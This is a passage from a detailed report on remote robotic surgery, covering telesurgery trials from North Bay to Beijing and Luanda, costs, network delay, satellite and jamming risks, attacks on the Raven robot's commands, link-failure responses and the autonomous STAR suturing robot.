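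The team also chose gallbladder removal for its low risk, and this patient because her condition wasn't acute, the Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported. Brower (2002), in *The cutting edge in surgery*, put the cost at more than a million euros. The article also cited a German surgeon, Ferdinand Köckerling, whose objection has held up well. He said a second team of surgeons would still have to be in the room in case of complications.

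### A regular service for a smaller town

In February 2003, surgeons at a teaching hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, began operating remotely on patients in North Bay, a smaller town 400 kilometers north. *Establishment of the World's First Telerobotic Remote Surgical Service* (Anvari, McKinley and Stein, 2005) describes the first 21 patients. Thirteen had a fundoplication, in which the surgeon wraps the top of the stomach around the lower esophagus to stop acid reflux. Six had part of the bowel removed, and two had a hernia repaired.

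The surgery's signals had priority on a commercial network that banks and government offices also used. The delay was 135 to 140 milliseconds, nearly as long as the delay across the Atlantic. The network caused only 14 milliseconds of this, and compressing and decompressing the video caused the rest. The surgeon in Hamilton noticed the delay but adapted to it.

No patient had serious complications during surgery, and no surgeon had to convert to an open operation. The robot's grasper tore the outer layer of the colon in two patients, both times in a segment that the surgeons then removed. When the signal faltered during one bowel operation, the Hamilton surgeon switched to the backup line in less than a second. Two of the reflux patients had some trouble swallowing two weeks after surgery, and a third had chest pain.

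A local surgeon took part in every operation and often did much of it. In half of the reflux operations, the North Bay surgeon did most of the delicate work while the Hamilton surgeon assisted through the robot. In the bowel operations, the Hamilton surgeon freed the colon and the North Bay surgeon cut out the diseased part through a small incision. For the 15th patient, the team tried putting the robot's arms on the other side of the table. The instruments then seemed to move the wrong way on the Hamilton surgeon's screen, so the North Bay surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole tools and took advice over the link.

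The local surgeon had learned advanced keyhole surgery through short courses and mentoring rather than a full fellowship. Anvari and colleagues thought the main benefit of the service was letting such surgeons gain experience with an expert's help. If it succeeds, the hospital will gradually need the remote surgeon less.

### Why the practice stalled

The Canadian team planned to connect eight teaching hospitals with 32 rural communities within three years. A later account, *Remote telepresence surgery*, reports 22 operations, one more than the earlier count. In 2021, researchers at the University of Washington held a workshop on rural telesurgery with surgeons, engineers, hospital administrators and insurers. *Opportunities and Barriers to Rural Telerobotic Surgical Health Care in 2021* (Hansen, Saour and colleagues, 2022) says that the field still consisted of isolated demonstrations and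 a small series of patients.

The Japanese paper *Reappraisal of telesurgery in the era of high‐speed, high‐bandwidth, secure communications* attributes the limited use of telesurgery to the cost of dedicated lines, security concerns and delay. A Chinese paper on liver surgery, *Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy*, adds a lack of industry support and investment, which seems the stronger explanation, at least for Canada. The North Bay service ran on an existing commercial network, which its surgeons thought they could extend to other towns at little expense. But in 2003 Intuitive bought the company that made the Zeus, then stopped selling the robot, and hospitals bought the da Vinci for surgeons on site. Even Marescaux and colleagues doubted that telesurgery would be cost-effective if it only extended what surgeons were already doing.

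### The Chinese trials

Telesurgery revived in the 2020s, mostly in China, where new manufacturers built robots with remote operation in mind. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first trials at several hospitals. Surgeons removed the prostates of 11 patients and kidney tumors from seven others, operating from 450 to 2,200 kilometers away. Ten of the 18 operations used the shortest route. Signals took an average of 38 milliseconds to cross the network and back, and processing and displaying the video added roughly 40 more, so the total delay was about half what it had been in 2001.

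The remote surgeons completed all 18 operations. Four patients had mild complications such as fever, infection or pain. A local surgeon could have taken over immediately at a second console, but never needed to.

MicroPort, the manufacturer of another Chinese robot, the Toumai, reports much larger numbers. Its *Toumai® Laparoscopic Surgical Robot Surpasses 200 Global Commercial Orders* reports nearly 800 remote operations in more than 20 countries, with a success rate of 100 percent. These numbers show that telesurgery is no longer rare, but the success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counts as a failure. For example, it might count an operation as a success because the patient did well, even if a local surgeon had to finish it.

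The best evidence comes from the first randomized trial. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery, 36 to each. The patients had prostate cancer or a kidney tumor, and every surgeon had performed more than 500 robotic operations. Each link connected Beijing to a hospital 1,000 to 2,800 kilometers away. The network added an average of 20 to 48 milliseconds of delay, depending on the route.

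The researchers wanted to show that telesurgery was non-inferior to local surgery, meaning not much worse. An operation succeeded if the surgeons followed the planned steps, caused no obvious injury to a large vessel or neighboring organ, and didn't have to change methods or postpone the surgery because of a malfunction. Switching from the remote surgeon to the local one counted as a failure. To show non-inferiority, the researchers had to rule out a success rate for telesurgery 10 percentage points or more below that of local surgery.

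Telesurgery passed the test comfortably, with an estimated success rate 2 percentage points higher than local surgery and a 95 percent interval from 3 points lower to 15 points higher. The main analysis gives 36 successes out of 36 for telesurgery and 34 out of 36 for local surgery, but those totals include nine patients who withdrew, whose results the researchers estimated with a statistical model. Among the patients who had the assigned surgery, the remote surgeons succeeded with all 32 and the local surgeons with 30 of 31. The one failure was a local operation that was stopped before anesthesia because a cable had been crushed. Operating times, blood loss and recovery were similar for both groups. One patient had a heart attack after telesurgery, which the researchers judged not directly related to the operation.

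This is good evidence that an expert can do these two operations from another city, but weaker evidence about rare failures. None of the 32 operations failed, but the true failure rate could still be up to about 9 percent. The surgical teams judged their own success, though against criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. The hospitals also weren't short of surgeons. Twelve of the 32 remote patients were in Beijing, with the surgeon in one of the provincial cities.

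Each patient's operating room had a second console and a surgeon to use it. Wang and colleagues chose the 10-point margin with this in mind, since after most failures the local surgeon would continue with the same robot. Without that surgeon, a failure would leave the patient under anesthesia with nobody to finish the operation, and a 10-point margin would be far too wide.

### From Orlando to Luanda

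On June 14, 2025, the urologist Vipul Patel sat at a console in Celebration, near Orlando, Florida, and removed the prostate of a 67-year-old man in Luanda, Angola, about 11,000 kilometers away. It was the first of ten operations in a trial that the US regulator had approved. Angola has few specialists in prostate surgery and one of the highest death rates from prostate cancer in sub-Saharan Africa, so this patient was much more like the people telesurgery is supposed to help than the patients in Beijing were. Patel reported that the operation succeeded without technical problems.

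The Luanda hospital, however, already had a surgical robot and had worked with Patel's hospital group for several years on training and cancer screening. According to the news agency BSS, surgeons, anesthetists, nurses, engineers and a member of Patel's own team were in the operating area. In ABC News' *Exclusive look at groundbreaking remote robotic surgery* (2025), Patel said he always has his team with the patient so that they could "take over and finish the case" if the link failed.

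Five months later, surgeons used a similar link in the other direction, with the patient in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and the remote surgeon in Luanda. Moschovas, Cabral and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Surgical Collaboration*, call this telementoring, meaning that the remote surgeon mainly advises. The remote surgeon briefly took the console to demonstrate variations in technique, with a network delay of 132 milliseconds, while a local surgeon remained responsible for the whole operation. The surgeons divided the work much as in North Bay, except that the local surgeon was already an expert.

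### Does the hospital still need a surgeon?

*Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes five operations between two university hospitals in São Paulo, over a distance of only five kilometers. They used the hospitals' existing wired network, and the console displayed a delay of about 12 milliseconds. Two of the operations needed the backup arrangements. Near the end of the first operation, a prostate removal, a cable came loose on the patient's side and cut the console off from the robot. The bedside surgeon took over and finished the last ten minutes or so without harm to the patient. During another operation, the power briefly failed at the patient's hospital, but its backup supply kept the robot running.

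The table shows who was with the patients in the main reports.

| Route | Distance | Remote patients | Surgeon with the patient | Finished by the local surgeon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York to Strasbourg | Over 6,000 km | 1 | Two surgeons, ready to stop the robot | 0 | Marescaux and colleagues |
| Hamilton to North Bay | 400 km | 21 | A keyhole surgeon who shared every operation | 1 | Anvari and colleagues |
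| Between four Chinese cities | 450 to 2,200 km | 18 | A surgeon with a second console | 0 | Tai and colleagues |
| Beijing and four other cities | 1,000 to 2,800 km | 32 | A surgeon with a second console | 0 | Wang and colleagues |
| Orlando to Luanda | 11,000 km | 1 | A surgical team | 0 | Patel |
| Within São Paulo | 5 km | 5 | A robotic surgeon able to finish alone | 1 | Artifon and colleagues |

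Local surgeons had to finish two of these roughly 80 operations, which is too few to give a reliable rate. The cause in North Bay was the position of the robot's arms, and in São Paulo it was a loose cable beside the patient. Both problems were local, as was the crushed cable in the Chinese trial, so even a perfect long-distance connection would not have prevented them.

No one has yet shown that telesurgery removes the need for a local surgeon. It is much more plausible that it can remove the need for a local specialist. North Bay had a surgeon who could finish a keyhole operation but lacked formal advanced training, and patients there received operations for which they might otherwise have had to travel. Many of the newer demonstrations provide little evidence even for this narrower claim. In the Shanghai to Kuwait series, reported in *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care*, both surgeons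 had completed specialist cancer training, and the hospital in Kuwait had already done more than 2,000 robotic operations. MicroPort's *Toumai® Surgical Robotic System Completes Cross-Border Telesurgery Between China and Thailand* (2026) describes three Thai urologists who operated from Shanghai on a patient in their own country.

The backup might not have to be as skilled as the remote surgeon. In principle, a general surgeon could move the robot aside, open the abdomen, control any bleeding and close the incision, leaving the rest of the operation for later. A medic or nurse could do much less, even with an expert giving instructions over a working link. None of the studies above involved operating on a patient with only a medic or nurse as backup, and the risk seems hard to justify when a planned operation can wait until the patient gets to a surgeon.

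### Why planned operations say little about trauma

ABC News also quoted Patel as hoping that remote surgeons might one day treat people in emergency rooms, "maybe even in the ambulance." The trials offer little support for this, because their patients were stable and carefully selected.

Wang and colleagues screened 381 patients and enrolled 72. They excluded anyone whose heart or circulation couldn't tolerate surgery, and anyone with a body mass index above 30. Before each remote operation, the hospitals consulted each other and engineers inspected and tested the connection. The surgeons knew from scans and biopsies what they had to remove. The median blood loss in both groups was 50 milliliters, about a fortieth of the two liters that would kill the soldier. The median remote operation lasted two and a half hours, while a damage control surgeon aims to finish in under 30 minutes.

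The patient whose operation was delayed by a crushed cable waited three days and did fine, but a patient with a bleeding liver would die during a delay that long.

Damage control surgery is also a different kind of work. A surgeon removing a prostate works in a clean field and follows a sequence she has practiced hundreds of times, and the trial's definition of success included keeping to the planned steps. A damage control surgeon has no such sequence, and keyhole instruments are a poor substitute for her hands. Planned remote operations do show that a distant surgeon can dissect and sew precisely. To learn whether that helps with trauma, researchers would have to test remote surgery on bleeding animals, with a team like the one at a forward post and without the usual hours of preparation.

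### What telesurgery costs a small hospital

In 2002, Marescaux and colleagues estimated that the robot cost about $1 million and a dedicated line $100,000 to $200,000 a year. If a hospital spreads the robot's price over ten years, the total is $200,000 to $300,000 a year. A small hospital doing 25 remote operations a year would pay $8,000 to $12,000 for each, and a hospital doing 200 would pay $1,000 to $1,500. These prices are old and leave out instruments, maintenance and staff, but they show how much the cost per operation depends on the number of patients, and rural hospitals are the least likely to have 200 suitable patients a year.

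The network connection is probably now the smaller problem. The São Paulo team used their hospitals' existing network, and Belgian surgeons performed a hysterectomy from 20 kilometers away over what *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* describes as a standard network connection. Robots may also get cheaper as more companies sell them.

Staff costs are harder to cut. The hospitals have paid for two surgeons instead of one, plus network engineers, often at both ends, although Marescaux and colleagues expected routine telesurgery to add only the cost of the robot and the transmission. Participants at Hansen and colleagues' workshop asked who would pay to train the rural team, who would know how to fix the robot and how many operations would justify the investment. They didn't have the answers, and the Chinese trial didn't study costs. A remote surgeon also depends on the local hospital's equipment.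 After one of the São Paulo operations, on a patient's throat, the bedside surgeon hesitated to call the arrangement safe because the hospital lacked proper equipment for head and neck surgery.

Telesurgery should be compared with sending the patient to a larger hospital or bringing the specialist to the small one. Anvari and colleagues note that both are expensive in a country as large as Canada, and a patient who stays in town also avoids the journey. But if the hospital has to employ a capable surgeon anyway, telementoring may provide much of the benefit for less. Hiba, Hoteit and Ftouni, in *The role of robotic telesurgery and telementoring in low- and middle-income countries*, argue that telesurgery is expensive, needs a lot of bandwidth and does little to build local skill, whereas an expert can guide a local team over a fairly simple video and audio link. The surgeon in North Bay finished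 the 15th operation this way, using ordinary keyhole instruments with spoken guidance from a colleague in Hamilton.

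## Delay, lost connections and attacks on the link

Most remote operations on patients have run over fiber-optic lines or fast mobile networks that engineers tested beforehand. A ship or an isolated clinic might have only a satellite link, and at a forward post the enemy might jam the signal. A surgeon working over such a link sees the result of each movement late and may lose the video entirely.

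### Where the delay comes from

When the surgeon moves her hand, the console measures the movement, the network carries the command to the robot, and the motors move the instrument. The camera films the result, a computer compresses the video, the network carries it back, and a second computer decompresses it for her screen. The round-trip delay is the total time these steps take, so a better network removes only part of it. In the trial by Tai and colleagues, about half the delay came from processing and displaying the video.

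Distance sets a lower limit on delay. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, two thirds of its speed in empty space. If the surgeon is 10,000 kilometers away, the command and the returning picture travel a total of 20,000 kilometers, which takes about 100 milliseconds. Measured delays can come fairly close to this limit. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* gives a round trip of 28,000 kilometers for the operations between Shanghai and Kuwait, so the minimum delay was about 140 milliseconds, and the measured average was 164 milliseconds.

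A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, is 35,786 kilometers up. The surgeon's commands travel up to the satellite and down to the robot, and the video returns the same way. The four trips total about 143,000 kilometers, which takes 477 milliseconds at the speed of light, even if the surgeon and the patient are in neighboring towns. In practice the delay is longer. KeAi's *Geostationary Satellite Breaks Down Geographical Barriers in Ultra-Remote Robotic Hepatectomy* (2025), a publisher's news release about two liver operations in China, gives 632 milliseconds.

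Satellites in low orbit avoid most of this delay. Starlink's fly at about 550 kilometers, so crossing that distance four times, up and down in each direction, takes only 7 milliseconds. *A New Technological Approach to Robotic Telesurgery with Starlink* (Ueda, Kanno and Sato, 2025) describes removing part of a pig's lung from 1,000 kilometers away, with an average network delay of 130 milliseconds. The height of the satellites and the distance on the ground account for less than 20 milliseconds of that, so most of the delay presumably came from equipment on the ground.

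The last column of the table shows how far an instrument moving at 20 millimeters per second travels during each delay.

| Link | Delay | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber, 10,000 km, minimum | 100 ms | 2 mm |
| Low-orbit satellite, minimum | 7 ms | 0.1 mm |
| Low-orbit satellite, measured by Ueda and colleagues | 130 ms | 2.6 mm |
| Geostationary satellite, minimum | 477 ms | 9.5 mm |
| Geostationary satellite, reported by KeAi | 632 ms | 12.6 mm |

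If an instrument moving at 20 millimeters per second catches a vein, a half-second delay means it will travel another 10 millimeters before the surgeon's command to stop can reach it, even if she reacts instantly. In the liver, that could turn a small tear into a large one.

### How much delay surgeons can handle

Surgeons adapt to delay mostly by slowing down. The hand approaches its target normally when the delay is short, but with a longer delay the surgeon overshoots, corrects too late and overshoots the other way, according to a review cited in *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model*. She can avoid this by making small movements and waiting to see the effect of each, which is safe but slow.

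In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022) measured how delay affected 34 people using a surgical robot. The targets slid back and forth 12 times a minute, roughly as organs move with breathing. In the hardest task, moving rings from one hand to the other and onto rods, the typical time rose from 41 seconds with no delay to 51 seconds at 100 milliseconds and 59 seconds at 150. The number of mistakes changed less at first, then rose steeply between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

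The team set the longest acceptable delay at 100 milliseconds, partly because surgeons experienced with robots were about as fast with that delay as beginners were with none. This is a strange standard, since a beginner shouldn't be doing the operation. The experienced group had only five people, so the team could easily have missed a real difference between the two groups.

Some experiments found larger effects. *A Digital Twin for Telesurgery under Intermittent Communication* (Wang, Barragan and colleagues, 2024) cites tests in which a delay of 250 to 500 milliseconds doubled task time. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) had three students move three rubber blocks with the Raven, a research robot from the University of Washington. Without added delay, they needed 33 to 65 seconds. When each message in either direction was delayed by a random 300 to 700 milliseconds,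 they needed 229 to 745 seconds. Most of the students who rated the tasks found a shorter random delay of 100 to 250 milliseconds the hardest. The sample was too small to confirm this, but it makes sense that people have trouble adapting to a delay that keeps changing.

Other researchers report that surgeons can tolerate much longer delays. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes Canadian tests of the Zeus robot, on bench tasks and on a pig, over a cable with a delay of 64 milliseconds and a satellite link with a delay of 580. The researchers saw little effect below 400 milliseconds and put the limit at about 600. Capacity may have mattered more than delay to surgeons using Canadian satellites. According to Satellite Today's *Satellite Latency No Problem For Surgeons* (2007), attempts at telesurgery failed on links below 3 megabits per second, and the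 researchers recommended at least 5.

The test most relevant to military use also produced the most optimistic results. Bartlett, Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care*, did 26 operations on cadavers between two universities 681 miles apart, using a modified MIRA, the two-pound robot. They added delay electronically to imitate a satellite link, for totals of 78 to 378 milliseconds. A senior surgeon's ratings of the work didn't fall as the delay rose, and the bowel operations got faster. Delay can't have made them faster, so the surgeons were probably improving with practice, which could also have hidden some of the harm from delay. Cadavers also don't breathe or bleed, and the authors say their times leave out the work of controlling bleeding. Several of them work for the companies that supplied the robot and the connection.

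These limits are closer than they look, because researchers include different delays in their totals. Nankaku and colleagues left out the robot's own mechanical lag, which they put at up to 100 milliseconds, whereas Bartlett and colleagues included 50 milliseconds for their robot. A limit of 100 milliseconds in the Japanese experiment could therefore be almost 200 with the robot's lag included.

Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026), in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, conclude from earlier studies that delays under 200 milliseconds are ideal and delays of 200 to 320 may be manageable, while precision drops substantially beyond 500 to 700. Fong, Raptis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery*, report an international consensus that the total delay should be below 300 milliseconds, and ideally below 200. The Japan Surgical Society's guidelines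 are stricter, at 100 milliseconds. A long fiber link or a low-orbit satellite usually meets the international standard, but a geostationary satellite never can.

All of these limits hold only if the surgeon can take her time. A patient having a prostate removed can spend an extra hour under anesthesia, but the soldier with the torn liver can't. If delay doubles the length of a 30-minute damage control operation, he bleeds for another half hour, even when the surgeon makes no extra mistakes.

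### Liver surgery by satellite

Surgeons from the Chinese army's General Hospital have operated on patients through a geostationary satellite link. SatNews' *Surgery via satellite* (2025) reports five operations on the liver, gallbladder or pancreas. The surgeons were in Tibet, Yunnan and Hainan, and the patients were in Beijing.

KeAi describes two liver operations over the same satellite, one on a 68-year-old man with liver cancer and the other on a 56-year-old man with a benign tumor of blood vessels. The operations took 105 and 124 minutes, each patient lost about 20 milliliters of blood, and both left the hospital within a day. Software compensated for the 632-millisecond delay by predicting movements and correcting the robot's arms. According to the release, this kept the arms' error to about 0.3 millimeters, compared with more than 2 millimeters for conventional methods.

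This is an impressive result, since the delay was about twice the limit that Fong and colleagues recommend. But software can only predict what follows from the movements so far, so if a vessel burst, the surgeon would still see the blood more than 600 milliseconds late. The operations didn't test this because the patients hardly bled. The satellite link also had a 5G mobile network as a backup, which took over within 280 milliseconds if the satellite failed, but places that need the satellite don't have good 5G coverage.

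Rong Liu, who led the work, says it extends a robot's range from 5,000 to 150,000 kilometers. The larger figure is roughly the distance a signal travels in two round trips between the ground and the satellite. It can't be the distance between surgeon and patient, because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart.

### The Raven in the desert and under the sea

The Raven has been used outside the laboratory more often than most research robots. *Raven* (Li, Hannaford and Rosen, 2019) describes it as compact and cheap, with open-source software, and reports that 18 research institutes had adopted it. Its slim, cable-driven arms hold keyhole instruments.

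In one trial, a team set up a Raven surgical robot in the Mojave Desert and operated it over the internet. A small unmanned aircraft relayed the signals over the last stretch, where there was no cable. Bonaci and colleagues call the robot the Raven II, but the trial report they cite dates from 2008, so it was probably the earlier version. Such an aircraft could plausibly connect a forward post, because a radio in the air can reach past hills and buildings. The team found that reliable operation depended on the length and variability of the delay, lost or out-of-order messages, and equipment failures. Bonaci and colleagues give no times or error rates, so their account shows that the arrangement could work but not how well.

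The Raven also took part in NASA's undersea program, NEEMO, whose crews practice for space missions by living in a seabed habitat. Wang, Barragan and colleagues mention this as an attempt to bring telesurgery to the ocean floor but give no results. No opponent was trying to break the link in either setting.

### Attacks on the robot's commands

In laboratory tests with student volunteers, Bonaci and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to the network could alter the surgeon's commands, override her completely, or halt the robot and keep it from restarting. They also warned that an attacker might alter the video so that a surgeon would harm the patient while believing she was acting correctly.

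In one test, most of the five volunteers noticed that their commands to the robot had been altered. All five finished the task, usually adjusting within a second and a half, but some combinations of interference made them drop blocks or move the robot's arms out of bounds. They also knew an attack was possible, which a surgeon in the middle of an operation might not know.

An attack that forces the robot to halt is harder to defend against because it exploits a safety feature. The Raven goes into an emergency stop when its software detects a fault or a dangerous command. This protects the patient from a runaway arm, but it also lets an attacker end the surgery by triggering the stop.

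The main defenses are encryption and authentication, both ordinary security measures. Bonaci and colleagues recommended applying them to every message so that the robot obeys only the surgeon's console. In their test, encryption used about 3 megabytes of memory and put no noticeable load on the processor. They also proposed limiting how fast the robot acts on a burst of commands and watching the link for signs of a second sender. They doubted that computers could encrypt the video quickly enough, but Fong and colleagues now recommend end-to-end encryption for both the video and the commands.

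The Raven was a research machine, so the study doesn't show that hospital robots have the same weaknesses. The researchers thought it was almost certainly an oversight that the Raven accepted commands from any source, but they expected most of the attacks to be relevant to other remotely controlled robots. A manufacturer can largely prevent forged commands, but encryption doesn't stop an enemy from blocking the signal.

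### Jamming and cutoffs in Ukraine

Satellite links drop out even when no one attacks them. During the Starlink operation on the pig, the picture broke up or the robot lagged for a few seconds about every five minutes, or more than 30 times in 2 hours and 44 minutes. Heavy rain or switching between satellites may have caused the interruptions. Fong and colleagues recommend a network that works 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. If each interruption lasted three seconds, they totaled almost a third of that in this one operation.

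Jammers make the link worse by transmitting noise on a receiver's frequencies, so that it can't pick out the signal. Ukrainian drone crews told Reuters that Russia had put jammers near towns and military sites, and that some of the jammers could disrupt Starlink (South China Morning Post, *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine's drones*, 2026). By November there were more jammers and they were harder to find, according to the electronic-warfare specialist Serhii Beskrestnov (Mukhina, *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers*, 2026). He suggests that each covers about 25 square kilometers, a circle less than three kilometers in radius. Many of these jammers protect Russian-held areas from drones, so a Ukrainian aid post well behind its own lines may be out of their reach.

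The clearest medical example of lost connections involves a robot vehicle that carries the wounded. In CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline*, a navigator named Eugene describes guiding one with a casualty aboard across 1.7 kilometers of exposed ground. It took two and a half hours because Starlink dropped out every five meters. Taken literally, that is about 340 interruptions, or one every 26 seconds. He guessed that 95 of 100 such missions would fail. Trees as well as jamming interfere with the signal, and a dish at a fixed post with a clear view of the sky should do better than one on a moving vehicle. But a robot with its instruments in a bleeding liver can't wait long for the signal to return, as a vehicle on the road can.

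A link can also fail because its owner restricts it. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, began losing their connections above 160 kilometers per hour. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80, then rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026), which cites media sources blaming the Trump administration. The cause was still in dispute in December. According to *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026), Kyiv says SpaceX cited a technical problem, while Elon Musk says he restricted only Starlink. A speed limit could cut off a robot in an ambulance or a helicopter but wouldn't affect one in a bunker, whereas a complete shutdown would affect both.

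A forward post could reduce these risks by using several kinds of link. Ukrainian ground robots use Starlink, fiber, Wi-Fi and networks of small radios. CEPA puts the usual signal range at about 7 kilometers, or 30 with a transmitter on a small aircraft, much like the Raven's relay in the desert. A presentation at MHSRS, a US military medical research conference, lists fiber control as the step after radio control for casualty robots, followed by AI assistance and full autonomy. Fiber suits a surgical robot better than a vehicle because the surgical robot stays in one place. Radio jamming can't affect the signal in the cable, and 30 kilometers of cable would add only 0.3 milliseconds of delay. But shells and heavy vehicles can cut the cable, and soldiers would have to lay it before anyone was wounded.

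### What the robot does when the link fails

The simplest and most common response to a lost connection is for the robot to freeze. If the satellite link had failed during the Chinese liver operations, the robot's arms would have held their position while the connection switched to the backup.

Whether freezing is safe depends on what the instruments are doing. A clamp frozen shut on an artery still protects the patient, but a needle frozen halfway through the liver may tear it, because the liver moves with each breath. Remotely driven cars pose the same problem. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) argues that braking at once is a simple but unsafe response to a lost connection, because the car may stop in a dangerous place and have no system aboard that can drive it on.

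The surgeon may be able to keep working through very short interruptions. Wang, Barragan and colleagues built a digital twin, a simulation that copies the robot and its surroundings. When the link drops, the real robot freezes and the surgeon continues with a simulated instrument drawn over the last camera picture. When the link returns, the robot repeats her movements at double speed until it has caught up. Eight engineering students tried this on a pegboard, with interruptions of about 0.8 seconds separated by about 3.2 seconds of connection. They finished 23 percent faster on average than when the controls locked during interruptions.

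The method is designed for short interruptions and scenes that hardly change. In a wounded abdomen, blood might cover a vessel while the surgeon was working on the simulation, and the robot would then replay movements she had planned without seeing the blood. The surgeon would need to be able to cancel the replay.

If the connection is lost, withdrawing the instruments would clear the way for someone to operate by hand, but it could also injure the patient. Pulling back a closed grasper would tear whatever it held, and opening a clamp could restart the bleeding it had stopped. The robot would have to detect what each instrument was holding before moving it, so even withdrawal would be a small autonomous task.

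Handing over to someone beside the patient has worked best so far. Artifon and colleagues report one interruption of the robot's commands in their five cases, when a cable came loose in São Paulo and the bedside surgeon finished the operation. Fong and colleagues recommend that a local surgeon who can perform the procedure or control bleeding always be on site, and that this surgeon be in the room for the critical parts of any operation with more than a 1.5 percent risk of major bleeding. The soldier is already bleeding heavily, so under these recommendations a remote surgeon could operate on him only if another surgeon was there too.

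A medic at Role 1 could move the robot away, give blood and press on a wound he could reach. But keyhole surgery leaves only a few small holes, and he can't pack a liver with gauze through them. Speech needs far less capacity than video, so a voice connection might survive and let the surgeon keep talking to him. Ueda and colleagues put their voice and video call on a separate internet connection, which had no problems. A separate line for speech would be a cheap precaution for any remote operation.

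The remaining choice is for the robot to continue alone. *Prompt2Auto* (2025) describes a laboratory robot arm that detects when its operator's connection has failed or become too slow, then finishes the movement already under way. A surgical robot could do this to a very limited extent. If the surgeon had placed an open clip around a vessel just before the link failed, the robot could close the clip and hold still, but it would need to detect whether the vessel had moved since the surgeon last saw it. Finding the next bleeding vessel would be much harder, and whether a robot should try that without a surgeon is also an ethical and legal question.

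## Robots that perform surgical steps alone: STAR and SRT-H

A robot that can finish a surgical step by itself needs less guidance from a distant surgeon and relies less on the communication link. Engineers have built several robots that sew, clip or cut soft tissue while people supervise. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sewed together the cut intestines of living pigs in 2016, and did it again through small openings in 2022. In 2025, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H) clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders removed from pigs. The engineer Axel Krieger helped build both robots.

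### Why soft tissue is difficult

Like ROBODOC, robots for laser eye surgery and hair transplants work on a target that stays still. Strickland explains in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that staff can hold an eye or a head in place. An intestine moves when the patient breathes and when its own muscles contract, and it stretches when an instrument pulls on it. Each stitch also shifts the tissue where the next one should go, so a plan made before the operation soon becomes inaccurate.

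*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* points out that anatomy also varies from person to person and that different organs can look very similar. Blood, fat and the instruments obscure the camera's view. Mistakes are also harder to correct, since a robot can't undo a cut to a bile duct the way a warehouse robot can pick up a dropped box. In *Open-H-Embodiment*, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) list irreversible actions among the reasons models trained on general robot tasks fail at even basic surgical ones.

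### STAR's stitches

STAR's task was anastomosis, sewing the two ends of a cut intestine back together. The stitches have to be tight and evenly spaced, or the intestine's contents leak into the abdomen.

In the 2016 experiment, the team began by placing fluorescent markers on a pig's bowel. One camera followed the markers in near-infrared light while another measured the tissue's shape in three dimensions. Software used these images to plan where to stitch, adjusted the plan as the tissue moved, and guided a robot arm with a sewing tool. The bowel lay outside the pig's body, where the team could hold it steady, and an operator checked each stage of each stitch.

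All four pigs that STAR operated on survived without complications, according to *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible*, from Children's National, the hospital that developed the robot. STAR's stitches were more even than those of experienced surgeons and withstood more pressure before leaking. But its fastest operation took 35 minutes, while a surgeon sewing by hand took eight. The hospital compared the 35 minutes with the 30 to 90 minutes that a keyhole anastomosis takes in patients. That comparison favors the robot, because the pigs had open surgery.

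STAR's developers later reported that it placed only 57.8 percent of the stitches without any adjustment by a person. Strickland writes that the researchers helped in about 40 percent of trials, but this is probably the same result, which counts stitches rather than operations. Blake Hannaford, one of the engineers who developed the Raven, told her that humans had placed the markers and that surgeons often join bowel with a stapler, which takes seconds. Speed matters even more for the soldier with the torn liver. If the fragment has also cut his bowel, a damage control surgeon will close the ends quickly and leave them to be rejoined in a later operation.

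Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, repeated the task inside the abdomen. One robot arm held the sewing tool and another held the cameras. Threads through the abdominal wall suspended the bowel, which still moved with each breath. The work went as follows:

1. The operator started the planning. A neural network, trained on 9,294 examples of moving and resting bowel, detected when the tissue was still between breaths. In live pigs it was right about 90 percent of the time.
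2. STAR measured the surface of the bowel and drew up two plans for stitches between the markers. It threw out plans in which the tool would have collided with tissue.
3. The operator chose either evenly spaced stitches or a version with extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent.
4. STAR placed one stitch, waited while an assistant cleared the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight.
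5. STAR measured the bowel again. If the tissue had shifted by more than 3 millimeters, the software alerted the operator to start a new plan. Otherwise it went on with the old one.
6. If a stitch missed, the operator moved the tool by a few millimeters and had STAR repeat it.

In the live pigs, the operator also adjusted the robot's starting position and approved each firing of the needle. This is supervised autonomy at about Level 3.

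The team compared STAR with surgeons who used a da Vinci or hand-held keyhole instruments.

| Test | Stitches | Extra attempts per stitch | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, phantom bowel | 118 | 0.17 | 55 minutes |
| Surgeons with a da Vinci, phantom bowel | 139 | 0.44 | 32 minutes |
| Surgeons by hand, phantom bowel | 111 | 1.03 | 51 minutes |
| STAR, four live pigs | 86 | 0.34 | 62 minutes |
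| Surgeon by hand, one live pig | 21 | 0.43 | 26 minutes |

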